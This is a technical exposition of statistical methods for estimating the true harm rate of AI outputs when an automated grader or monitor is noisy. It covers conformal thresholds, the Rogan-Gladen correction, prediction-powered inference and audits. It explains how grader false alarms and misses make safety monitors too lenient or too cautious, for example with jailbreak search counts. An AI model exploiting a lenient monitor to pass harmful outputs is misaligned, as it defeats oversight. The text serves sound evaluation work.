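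The limit applies to whatever the labels measure. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) describe a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of an assistant's released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. They state that their guarantee covers only failures that the check detects, and leave open the extension to language-model graders. If the check missed 20% of real failures and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 6.25%.

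#### When noise makes the threshold cautious

The main theoretical result on noisy labels concerns conformal prediction, a related method that returns a set of possible labels for each item. The method scores how badly each label fits the item and finds a cutoff that about 90% of the labelled examples score below. For a new item, it returns every label that scores below the cutoff. This set contains the item's label at least 90% of the time.

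Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* that label noise makes this method cautious if the noise tends to raise the scores. The noisy labels then tend to fit their items less well than the true labels do, which raises the cutoff. By construction, a new item's noisy label scores below this cutoff at least 90% of the time. Its true label tends to score lower, so it falls below the cutoff at least as often.

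For classification, they show that two conditions are enough: the noise makes the possible labels more equally likely without changing their ranking, and the returned sets contain the most likely labels. Random flips at a moderate rate meet the first condition. In a test on photographs, they set the cutoff using labels from one annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on 5% of the images. The sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time, against a target of 90%.

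Einbinder and colleagues extend the argument to risk control. In one experiment, they used 105 images labelled by individual annotators to set a threshold for detecting objects. The share of real objects that the system missed stayed within the limit, even though the annotators missed or wrongly added an average of 1.75 labels per image. The proof for this case assumes that each label has less than a 50% chance of being flipped and that the image fully determines the true labels.

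The first version of *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) argued that correcting for label noise was unnecessary except in pathological cases. The more careful 2024 version guarantees conservative prediction sets only when the noise increases variability. It also proves that for any noise that changes the distribution of labels, some scoring rule will produce sets that contain the true label less often than they would with clean labels.

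#### When noise makes the threshold too permissive

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, reply that noise can shift the result in either direction, and they give a formula for the size of the shift. For each label, they compare the scores of items that truly have it with those of items given that label in the data. The method is cautious if the true group tends to have lower scores, and falls short of its target if the true group tends to have higher ones.

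The running example shows both outcomes. Suppose a developer wants a monitor to catch 90% of harmful outputs and sets its threshold to catch 90% of the 650 outputs that the grader flagged, or 585. Only 160 of the 650 are truly harmful. If the monitor gives those 160 the highest suspicion scores, it catches them all. But the grader's false alarms might look more suspicious than the real harm, as lurid fiction can look worse than calm but dangerous advice. If the monitor ranks all 490 false alarms first, it catches only 95 of the 160 harmful outputs, or 59%. The developer set the threshold without the 40 harmful outputs that the grader missed, so the monitor may miss those too.

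Sesia and colleagues prove that the standard method is cautious if the noise depends only on an item's true label and the model tends to give a label better scores on items that truly have it. They add that it is unclear how to check the second condition in practice. Lurid fiction violates the first condition, because the grader mislabels a particular kind of safe output rather than safe outputs at random.

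They also object to the assumption that caution is harmless, since needlessly large sets are less informative to the user. Their method estimates the shift and removes it, but this requires knowing how the noise works, at least within bounds.

#### Random flips compared with a lenient grader

Salem and colleagues measured the downside of this caution. They had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, answer school science questions with an error limit of 10%, and flipped some of the labels used to set the threshold. The table gives averages over repeated random splits of the data.

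| Labels flipped | Questions answered | True error rate among answers | Trials that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 6.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 0% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the system stopped breaking its limit but answered only 8.5% of the questions. Salem and colleagues present this as a test of their hierarchical method, which sets separate thresholds for different groups of questions. But the first row is identical to their results for the ordinary single-threshold method, so the experiment probably tested the ordinary method instead.

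The collapse follows from the formula for random flips. When 10% of labels are flipped, even perfect answers appear wrong 10% of the time, so a threshold can meet a 10% limit only when the sample happens to contain unusually few flips. In general, random flips make any limit below the flip rate impossible to meet. Labels with 1% random errors would be almost useless to a developer who wanted less than 0.1% of released outputs to be harmful.

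A lenient grader would have the opposite effect, making the system answer more questions than it should. Suppose the grader never marks a correct answer as wrong but misses some real errors. The apparent error rate among the answers is then the true rate multiplied by one minus the miss rate. A threshold that seems to meet a 10% limit therefore allows a true error rate of 12.5% if the grader misses 20% of errors, and 20% if it misses half. Random flips are easier to notice because they make the system decline so many questions, whereas with a lenient grader the measured error rate looks fine.

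Einbinder and colleagues saw the same reversal in a simulation with ten classes. When they changed 5% of the labels at random, a classifier given the exact label probabilities covered the true label about 94% of the time, above its 90% target. When they swapped labels between the rarest and the most common classes, coverage fell. They note that such errors are plausible in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormal case as normal. A grader that passes rare harmful outputs as safe makes the same kind of mistake. A developer therefore can't judge whether a threshold is cautious from the total share of wrong labels.

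### Searching and selecting with the grader

The direction of the bias also depends on how people use the grader's verdicts. Testers who look for weaknesses often generate many outputs for one request and record a failure if the grader flags any of them. Each extra output adds another chance of a false alarm.

If all *K* outputs are safe and the grader's errors are independent, the chance that it passes every one is (1 − false-alarm rate)^*K*. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

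chance of a false success = 1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that a 1% false-alarm rate produces a false success on 39.5% of requests when testers search 50 outputs per request. With 100 outputs the figure is 63%, so a test with 50 requests would report about 32 false successes even if no output was harmful. To keep false successes to 5% of requests at 100 outputs per request, the grader would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per output.

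Searching also reduces the effect of the grader's misses. If a batch contains three harmful outputs, a grader with a 20% miss rate has only a 0.8% chance of missing all of them, again assuming its errors are independent. False successes still accumulate, so a long search usually overstates how many requests produce harm.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the grader's errors are independent. If the 100 outputs are nearly identical, the grader may judge them all the same way, and the chance of a false success could stay close to 1%. Without assuming independence, we know only that the chance is at most *K* times the false-alarm rate. For 100 outputs and a 1% rate, that limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Having a person check one flagged output per request is a remedy that takes little work. Counting only confirmed failures then gives a lower bound, because the checked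 output may be a false alarm even when another output from the same request was harmful.

#### Choosing the system with the lowest measured risk

Selection has the opposite effect when a developer measures several candidate systems and reports the figure for the one with the lowest measured risk. Suppose each candidate's measured risk is right on average. The lowest figure is never higher than the safest candidate's figure, so on average it can't exceed the safest candidate's true risk. The chosen candidate's true risk is at least that high, so the reported figure is on average too low or, at best, exactly right.

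The effect can be large even if the candidates are all the same. Suppose ten versions of an assistant each have a long-run measured risk of 6.5%, and the developer grades 2,000 outputs from each. The standard error is about 0.55 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten measured risks will average about 5.65%. With 100 versions, it would average about 5.1%. Grading new outputs from the version with the lowest measured risk removes this part of the error.

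Grading new outputs, however many, does not help when the same grader is more lenient towards one version. Suppose one version has a true risk of 4%, twice that of the others, but writes in a style that raises the grader's miss rate to 80%. Its measured risk would be 5.6%, and the developer would probably choose it over the others, whose measured risk would be 6.5%.

In both examples the winning figure is still above the true risk, because the grader's false alarms add about five points to every candidate's figure. Selection lowers the winning figure relative to the grader's usual bias, but the figure can stay above the true risk if that bias is upward and large enough. If the developer has already corrected for the average bias, selection will tend to make the corrected figure too low.

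*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) analyses the same problem in engineering design, where an approximate model predicts the value of each candidate and the engineer picks the one with the best prediction. If the prediction errors average zero and large ones are rare, the prediction for the chosen candidate is too optimistic by at most 2σ√(ln *N*) on average, where *N* is the number of candidates and σ measures the spread of the errors. This bound grows slowly but without limit as the number of candidates increases.

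They also show that a good average score gives little protection. If the model seriously overrates a share *p* of candidates, the chance that the top-rated of *N* candidates is one of them can be as high as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same expression as for a search over outputs. This worst case occurs when the overrated candidates always rank first. A model that seriously overrates only 1% of candidates could then pick an overrated one 63% of the time when it chooses from 100.

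### Auditing a cautious surrogate

Selection makes the chosen candidate look too good, so a developer might try to compensate by building a cautious surrogate. Ma and Zhao tested this idea on design problems rather than safety labels. Their surrogates predicted how well a machine-learning program would perform with different settings, and the true value came from training the program with those settings. They made a surrogate cautious by training it to predict a value near the bottom of the plausible range instead of the average. They guaranteed that the true value of a chosen candidate would not fall below its prediction by more than a fixed tolerance.

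Two models built by the same recipe each repeatedly chose the best of 100 candidates. The guarantee held for the first model but failed on 30% of the second model's deployments. This difference was hard to foresee from checks on randomly chosen candidates, where the first model overrated 9.0% beyond the tolerance and the second 11.6%. Ma and Zhao prove that the guarantee fails with probability at most *N* × *p*, where *N* is the number of candidates and *p* is the rate of such overrating. With 100 candidates and rates this high, that limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

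A second pair of models, which were not built to be cautious, overrated similar shares of random candidates (24.7% and 25.2%). But they differed even more than the first pair when each chose from 1,000 candidates. One never picked a seriously overrated candidate, and the other always did.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the model's choices directly. The auditor draws a set of candidates as in real use, lets the model choose one, measures the true value of that choice, and repeats. About 300 rounds without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

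A safety team could do the same for a search over outputs, because each round ends with one output for a person to judge. Auditing the choice between whole systems would take far more human labels, since every round would need enough of them to measure a system's true risk.

#### When an audit expires

An audit applies to one trained model and one source of candidates, so Ma and Zhao treat the result as a licence that expires when the model is retrained or the candidates change. They tested this by auditing models that predicted how well neural networks would classify one set of images. Each licence required 120 true evaluations, and all 12 held. They then changed the image set and used another 120 evaluations for each new licence, and all 24 new licences also held.

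Some old licences remained valid beyond the point where the theory could guarantee them. When the researchers gradually shifted the candidates towards weaker networks, the guarantee became useless after a shift of 3%, but actual failures exceeded the allowed rate only at a shift of about 20%. In real use nobody can observe the size of the shift directly, so only a new audit can show whether a licence still holds.

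In an example from Salem and colleagues, a threshold set with ordinary prompts stopped working when they asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among the model's answers rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

Khosravi and Huo's method keeps testing its thresholds during use, and one version withdraws old certificates at set intervals. In sixteen tests with deliberately difficult orderings of questions, it never exceeded its limit, but in nine it released no answers.

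A surrogate's own predictions can't justify continuing to rely on it. Ma and Zhao construct a case with two candidates in which the procedure counts the model's predictions as if they were measurements. Because these predictions match the model that produced them, its apparent confidence grows, and the procedure certifies the worse candidate every time without making any true evaluations. A grader that supplied the labels for its own audit could confirm its own errors in the same way, so each decision to keep using it requires new true labels.

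## Theory: correcting and bounding the risk with a few true labels

A sample labelled by both humans and the grader shows how often the grader errs, and a developer can use those error rates to remove the bias from the measured risk. But the sample is usually small, so the estimated error rates and the corrected risk are both uncertain. When harm is rare, correcting the grader's estimate can give a worse result than ignoring the grader and counting the outputs in the sample that humans labelled harmful.

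### Solving the equation for the true risk

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for screening tests, which miss some sick people and give some healthy people a positive result. It takes the short form of the equation for the measured risk (the false-alarm rate plus J times the true risk) and solves it for the true risk:

corrected risk = (measured risk − false-alarm rate) ÷ J

In the running example, this is (6.5% − 5%) ÷ 0.75, which gives back the true risk of 2%.

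The formula requires the grader's error rates on the outputs whose risk the developer wants to know. The double-labelled sample can contain a larger share of harmful outputs than ordinary traffic, because the error rates are calculated separately for truly harmful and truly harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to newer ones for that reason. Only tests can show whether the error rates also hold for a different system. If a grader flags nothing, J is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

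The corrected risk depends heavily on the estimated false-alarm rate. If the developer estimated that rate at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected risk would fall from 2% to 0.7%. At 7% it would be −0.7%, which Lee and colleagues would report as zero. A much larger error in the miss rate, 30% instead of 20%, would only raise the corrected risk from 2% to 2.3%.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected figure. Let *n* be the number of graded outputs, and let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the numbers of safe and harmful outputs in the double-labelled sample. The variance is the sum of three terms, divided by J²:

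- measured risk × (1 − measured risk) ÷ *n*
- (1 − true risk)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ *m*₀
- (true risk)² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ *m*₁

Grading more outputs costs little and shrinks the first term towards zero, but it doesn't shrink the second. If the developer estimates the false-alarm rate from 200 safe outputs, the second term alone gives the corrected risk a standard error of 2 percentage points, as large as the risk itself. If people labelled 200 random outputs and the developer ignored the grader, the standard error would be 1 point. The third term is small because it contains the square of the true risk. Even with ten harmful outputs, it would contribute a standard error of about 0.3 points.

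Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels between the two kinds to make the confidence interval as short as possible. In the running example, the best division is about 27 safe outputs for every harmful one. A balanced set of 100 safe and 100 harmful outputs would give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for 200 random outputs, because half of its labels help measure misses, and at this level of risk the developer mainly needs to learn about false alarms.

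### Subtracting the grader's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in 2023, does not estimate the two error rates separately. It has three steps:

1. Grade a large set of outputs and calculate the measured risk.
2. Have people label a random sample of the same kind of outputs, and grade that sample too. The share that the grader flags minus the share that people mark as harmful is the grader's average error.
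3. Subtract the average error from the measured risk.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful. The grader flags 16 of the harmful outputs and 49 of the safe ones, or 65 in total. The measured risk is then 6.5% and the true risk is 2%, so the grader's average error is 4.5 points. Subtracting this error from the measured risk gives 2%.

This method requires a random sample. If a developer added harmful examples until they made up half of the sample, the grader would miss more outputs than it wrongly flagged. Its average error would be −7.5 points, and the "corrected" risk would be 14%. A developer who knows each output's chance of entering the sample can remove this distortion by giving more weight to outputs with a lower chance.

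With a random sample, the method is less sensitive to sampling error than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose the sample of 1,000 happened to contain 60 false alarms instead of 49. The average error would be 5.6 points and the corrected risk would be 0.9%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 0.5%, because dividing by J magnifies the sampling error.

A tuned version of prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them:

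corrected risk = harmful share of the sample + λ × (measured risk − flagged share of the sample)

If λ is 0, this is the estimate from human labels alone, and if λ is 1, it is the ordinary version. The adjustment helps when a random sample happens to contain too many or too few harmful outputs. If the sample contains 30 in 1,000 instead of 20, the human labels alone give an estimate of 3%. The grader would flag about 7.3% of this sample but only 6.5% of all outputs, which suggests that the sample contains more harm than usual. The best value of λ in the running example is about 0.24, so the estimate falls from 3% to 2.8%. The adjustment is small because most of this grader's flags are false alarms, so its flag rate is a weak guide to how much harm the sample contains.

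Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. They also show that when both labels are either harmful or safe, no standard estimator based on the same data is more precise than the tuned version. The table applies their formulas to the running example, assuming that people label randomly chosen outputs and the developer can grade as many outputs as needed.

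| Method | Standard error with 200 human labels | Human labels needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.99 points | 196 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.10 points | 884 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.60 points | 510 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.90 points | 160 |

Only the tuned version does better than using the human labels alone. The standard errors are also somewhat misleading, because a sample of 200 outputs would include only about four harmful ones. About one such sample in 57 would include none, and the risk estimated from the human labels alone would then be zero.

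Chen and colleagues compared the methods on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons each, and treated 10% of the human choices as known. The tuned version's 90% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the ordinary version and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose widest interval covers almost every possible answer. But the usual formula for 41 to 49 human labels alone gives intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so using the graders apparently didn't reduce the number of human labels needed. The graders' estimated J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

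### How much human labelling a grader can save

The most that a grader can save depends on the correlation ρ between its labels and the true ones. Its square is:

ρ² = J² × true risk × (1 − true risk) ÷ [measured risk × (1 − measured risk)]

However many outputs the developer grades, each human label in a random sample can be worth at most this many human labels used alone:

ceiling = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

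Dorner and colleagues set out this limit for language-model graders. In the running example, ρ is about 0.43 and the ceiling is about 1.22, so adding the cheap labels can make 200 human labels worth at most 244. Halving the number of human labels would require a ρ of at least 0.71. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires that same ρ just to match human labels alone.

False alarms lower the ceiling most when harm is rare. If the false-alarm rate in the running example fell from 5% to 1%, the ceiling would rise to about 1.9. With no false alarms, it would be about 4.9, and the remaining limit would come from the fifth of the harm that the grader misses. In the earlier example, where the true risk is 0.01% and the grader has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is about 1.06. That grader is right on 99.9% of outputs, but it would save the developer at most 6% of the human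 labels.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give a rule for when to use a grader at all. They study a version without tuning, in which the developer grades every output and people label a random fraction of them. For harmful-or-safe labels, the grader is worth using only if:

disagreement rate < true risk × (1 − true risk) × human cost ÷ (human cost + grader cost)

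When human labels cost far more than the grader's, the last factor is close to 1. In the running example, the disagreement rate is 5.3%, above the limit of just under 2%, so the developer should spend the whole budget on human labels. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a disagreement rate of about 0.5%, which is below the limit. With that grader, if a human label cost 1,000 times as much as a grader label, people should check about 1.8% of the outputs.

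The ceiling assumes that people label random outputs and that the developer knows only the grader's verdict. Choosing which outputs people label can save more. In the running example, about 25% of flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.4% of those the grader passes. A developer could therefore sample the two groups separately, estimate the harmful share of each, and weight the results by the groups' sizes. With 200 labels, the standard formula for the best split assigns about 63 to flagged outputs and 137 to passed ones. The standard error would be about 0.63 points, and random sampling would need about 2.5 times as many labels to match it. But the 137 passed outputs would contain only 0.6 harmful ones on average, so many such samples would contain none and underestimate the risk.

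Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to graders that also produce uncertainty estimates. The probability that a person labels an output is proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it, and people always label the outputs on which the grader is least reliable. In their simulations, this helped most when the grader's errors were concentrated on certain outputs. If the grader is equally unreliable on every output, the method is the same as labelling at random.

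### Testing whether the risk is below a limit

Feng and colleagues designed a test of whether a system's true risk is below a limit. The test presumes that the system is unsafe until the data show otherwise. Suppose the limit is a true risk of 3%:

1. Estimate the grader's error rates from a double-labelled sample.
2. Convert the limit on the true risk into a limit on the measured risk. In the running example this is 5% + 0.75 × 3% = 7.25%.
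3. Lower the converted limit to allow for chance. For a 5% risk of approving a system exactly at the limit, subtract 1.645 standard errors.
4. Approve the system only if its measured risk is below the lowered limit.

The standard error in the third step combines the random variation in the measured risk with the uncertainty about both error rates:

variance = converted limit × (1 − converted limit) ÷ *n* + limit² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ *m*₁ + (1 − limit)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ *m*₀

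If the developer knew the error rates exactly, only the first term would remain. With 10,000 graded outputs, the lowered limit would be 6.8%, and the assistant with a measured risk of 6.5% would pass. If the developer had instead estimated the same error rates from 200 safe outputs and 50 harmful ones, the lowered limit would be 4.7%, and the assistant would fail. Even a perfectly safe assistant, whose measured risk would be about 5%, would usually fail.

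To approve the assistant at its measured risk of 6.5%, the developer would need labels for about 4,000 safe outputs. A test based on human labels alone, with 2% of them marked harmful, would need only about 790.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition for their test to beat human labels alone, assuming a large random double-labelled sample and an even larger number of graded outputs. The square of J must exceed:

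[limit² × miss rate × (1 − miss rate) ÷ true risk + (1 − limit)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − true risk)] ÷ [true risk × (1 − true risk)]

For the running example, this is about 2.7, while J² is 0.56. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5% for the grader to help at all.

Their experiments used more favourable conditions. In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the test did better than human labels alone when the grader was good, but worse when it was poor. The results were similar on public datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the test, especially with poor graders. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their test shows developers which error rate is causing the problem, which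 helps them choose or improve a grader.

An example from Feng and colleagues shows how the test can fail. A classifier for offensive tweets was wrong 41% of the time, above the limit of 30%. In one sample of 25 human-labelled tweets, the grader's estimated false-alarm rate was 53%, while in three other samples from the same data it was between 0% and 16%. The high estimate raised the converted limit to 67%, so the test wrongly approved the classifier, whose measured error rate was 45%. The same 25 human labels, used alone, put the error rate at 32% and led to the correct decision not to approve it. Feng and colleagues chose this sample to illustrate the failure, and the test should make such mistakes only about 5% of the time. But they warn that their approximations are less accurate when failures are rare or the human-labelled sample is very small.

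Formulas in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) show how much information a developer loses by not knowing the grader's error rates. Suppose the developer in the running example has 200 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. If the developer knew both error rates exactly, the combined data would be as informative as about 2,000 human labels. If the developer has to estimate the error rates from the same 200 human labels, the combined data are only as informative as about 243. Almost all of the information the grader could add therefore depends on knowing its error rates from some other source.

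### Using ranges for the error rates

If a developer has plausible ranges for the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a range for the true risk. The corrected risk falls when either rate rises, so the highest plausible values of both give the lower end of the range, and the lowest plausible values give the upper end.

Suppose the measured risk is 6.5%, the false-alarm rate is between 3% and 6%, and the sensitivity is between 70% and 90%:

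lowest true risk = (6.5% − 6%) ÷ (90% − 6%) ≈ 0.6%

highest true risk = (6.5% − 3%) ÷ (70% − 3%) ≈ 5.2%

The true risk could be anywhere between these values. The range contains no random error from the human labels, but its ends move with the measured risk, which varies from sample to sample. The range also does not show which values are more likely.

Knowing that the sensitivity was exactly 80% would hardly narrow this range, leaving the true risk between 0.7% and 4.5%. Knowing instead that the false-alarm rate was exactly 5% would shrink the range to between 1.8% and 2.3%. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on measuring how often the grader flags safe outputs.

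Feng and colleagues also tried setting a range for each estimated error rate in their test and moving any estimate outside its range to the nearest end. This made the test better at approving safe systems, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. But in their tightest version, the ranges extended only 1% to 5% either side of the true rates, which nobody would know in practice. If a range excludes the true rate, the test may approve unsafe systems too often.

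Shen and colleagues avoid relying on outside knowledge by calculating the ranges from the double-labelled sample itself. Their constrained-likelihood method has three steps:

1. For each error rate, use the human-labelled outputs to calculate a range that contains the true value with 75% probability, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 of 200 safe outputs, the range for its false-alarm rate would be roughly 3.7% to 7.3%.
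2. Consider every combination of a true risk, a false-alarm rate and a sensitivity in which the error rates stay within their ranges.
3. Choose the combination that makes the observed human and grader labels most probable.

The ranges prevent a few unusual labels from producing an extreme estimate, and they narrow as the sample grows. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, which is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels. A second version split the outputs into groups by the grader's confidence and estimated the error rates separately in each. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

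These gains are real but have a weak theoretical basis. Shen and colleagues use the same human labels to set the ranges and to estimate the risk, and their proofs do not cover this. Their proofs cover a simpler method that fixes each error rate at a single value. A wrong value causes a bias that does not disappear with more data. Fixing the values can still help with a small sample because it reduces random error, but beyond some sample size the bias outweighs this benefit.

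When the true risk is low, a mistake about the false-alarm rate causes much more bias than an equal mistake about the sensitivity. The ratio of the two biases is (1 − true risk) ÷ true risk, which is 49 in the running example.

### A test on real conversations

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) tested these methods on R-Judge, a public benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. The conversations cover programming, finance, the web, internet-connected devices and general applications. Experts had labelled each one for whether the assistant's behaviour posed a security risk, and it did in about 52.5% of them.

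The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave each conversation a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. It flagged about 65.5% of the conversations, 13 percentage points more than the experts did, and its labels had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. These figures imply that it missed about 8% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged about 36% of the safe ones.

In each of 1,000 trials, Merad and colleagues hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the risk with GLIDE, their software library for prediction-powered inference. They compared three ways of choosing the 100 conversations: at random, separately within each of the five subject areas, and favoring those the grader was unsure about. All three used a tuned correction.

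The correction removed the bias. With each method, the confidence intervals contained the true rate about as often as their confidence level implied. Intervals based on the grader alone failed to contain it even when Merad and colleagues set the confidence level to 95%.

The saving in human labels was smaller. The corrected 90% intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from the 100 human labels alone, a precision that would otherwise have taken 143 to 157 human labels. By the usual formula, the margin of error would fall from about 8 points to about 7. The Rogan–Gladen correction would have widened the margin, because it needs a correlation of 0.71 to match human labels alone and the correlation here was 0.59.

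These results fit the theoretical ceiling. With a correlation of 0.59, 100 random human labels can be worth at most 153. The formula gives about 140 when there are only 468 other conversations to grade. Sampling separately within each subject area gave the largest gain. It slightly exceeded the ceiling, which was possible because it used the subject as well as the grader's verdict. The grader's confidence scores helped, but no more than knowing the subject did.

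R-Judge is an easier case than most safety measurements because more than half of its conversations are risky. If the grader had the same error rates at a true risk of 2%, its correlation with the true labels would be about 0.16 and the ceiling about 1.03. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels in each group for the type of interval they used, but 100 labels over five subjects averaged only 20 per subject. The intervals still worked well, perhaps because harm was so common. If harm were rare, a group of 20 would often contain no harmful examples.

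A developer who repeats the estimate every week needs a further adjustment. If each weekly interval has a small chance of wrongly indicating that the risk is above its limit, a false alert becomes almost certain over enough weeks. GLIDE therefore includes a monitor that uses wider intervals, designed to keep the total chance of a false alert below a fixed level however often the developer checks. Because the monitor averages over the whole history, it takes longer to detect a new problem after a long safe period.

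### What cannot be corrected without further labels

The measured risk alone is not enough to determine the true risk, which statisticians therefore call "not identified." A measured risk of 6.5% could come from a perfect grader and a true risk of 6.5%, or from a perfectly safe assistant and a grader with a 6.5% false-alarm rate. Labeling more outputs with the same grader would make the 6.5% more precise but would not help distinguish between these two explanations.

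*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for graders that compare two answers and choose the better one. Such graders often prefer elaborate answers. A common remedy is to fit a statistical model with one term for each answer's quality and another for the grader's preference for elaboration, then remove the second term.

Comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's true quality from the grader's bias. Suppose the grader behaves as if an elaborate answer were worth three points and a plain one two. The elaborate answer may really be one point better, or the two may be equally good and the grader may add a point for elaboration. Both explanations predict the same choices in every comparison. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons by real graders. Every possible strength of the bias fitted the data equally well, and using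 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

The usual software still returns a result because it has a built-in assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. The correction worked when that assumption was true. Xu and colleagues wrote 30 answers to each question so that quality and elaboration were unrelated, then tried to find the best five. With five inexpensive graders, the correction increased the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. But on two public datasets, where better answers also tended to be longer, it removed real differences in quality and made the rankings worse.

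A grader's preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to correct, because the developer can show the same two answers in both orders. The answers' quality doesn't change, so any change in the verdict must come from the order. Xu and colleagues apply this idea to elaboration by writing the same content in plain and elaborate versions. Adding these pairs to the data let them separate the grader's preference for elaboration from real quality.

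They also propose using a small set of items with trusted labels to check whether a correction improves the results before applying it. With at least ten such items, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions, although their data can rule out only error rates above about 6%.

A safety team could use rewritten outputs to check whether a grader is more lenient towards one system's style. This would help to compare two systems, provided that rewriting an output does not change whether it is harmful. Measuring how much harm either system causes would still require true labels, because the grader might wrongly flag both versions of a safe output.

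A double-labelled sample can correct the grader only as far as its human labels are right. With the annotators from the earlier example, who wrongly mark 1% of safe outputs as harmful, every correction described here would eventually settle on an estimated risk of 2.98% instead of the true 2%. Nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake, so the developer would need more careful annotators to relabel at least some of the outputs.

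## Tests of reusing an old correction on a new system

Human labels are the expensive part of any correction, so a developer who releases a new version every few weeks would like to pay for them only once. The developer could measure the grader's error rates on the old version's outputs and use those rates to correct the measured risk of every later version. This works if the new version changes only how often harm occurs, but it can fail badly if the grader's error rates change too.

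### The case for reuse

Lee and colleagues simulated an evaluation in which half of the outputs were correct, while the share of correct outputs in the human-labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. The grader had the same error rates on both sets. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased across this range, but prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the share in the labelled sample differed from 50%.

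The grader's average error changes with the share of harmful outputs, unlike its miss and false-alarm rates. If the labelled sample comes from an old system, ordinary prediction-powered inference is therefore off by:

(1 − J) × (old true risk − new true risk)

Suppose the true risk in the running example doubles from 2% to 4%. The measured risk rises to 8%, and subtracting the old average error of 4.5 points gives 3.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 4%. Subtracting the old error is off by only 0.5 points here, but it would be off by 10 points with a grader with J = 0.6, as in the main simulation by Lee and colleagues, if the two systems' true rates differed by 25 points.

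The advantage of Rogan–Gladen depends on the grader having the same miss rate and false-alarm rate on both systems. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that developers normally use the same grader and instructions for both sets of outputs. But the same grader can still make more mistakes on one system's outputs than on the other's. They acknowledge that length or style may affect the verdict, and suggest estimating error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, which helps only if the developer knows which features affect the verdict.

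### What happens when the error rates change

Let δ be the change in measured risk caused by the new error rates alone, with the true risk held at its new value:

δ = (1 − true risk) × change in false-alarm rate − true risk × change in miss rate

The measured risk of the new system is then the old false-alarm rate, plus the old J times the true risk, plus δ. The old correction subtracts the first term and divides the rest by the old J, which leaves:

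corrected risk = true risk + δ ÷ J

Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7% on a new version whose true risk is still 2%. The measured risk rises from 6.5% to 8.46%, so δ is 1.96 points. The old correction gives (8.46% − 5%) ÷ 0.75, or 4.6%, which is more than twice the true risk. If the false-alarm rate had instead fallen to 3%, the corrected risk would have been −0.6%, and the developer would have reported zero.

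Because δ is a weighted combination of the two changes, it can't be larger than the larger of them. If neither error rate has moved by more than one point, the corrected risk is therefore off by at most 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3 points. For a weaker grader with J = 0.25, the limit would be 4 points.

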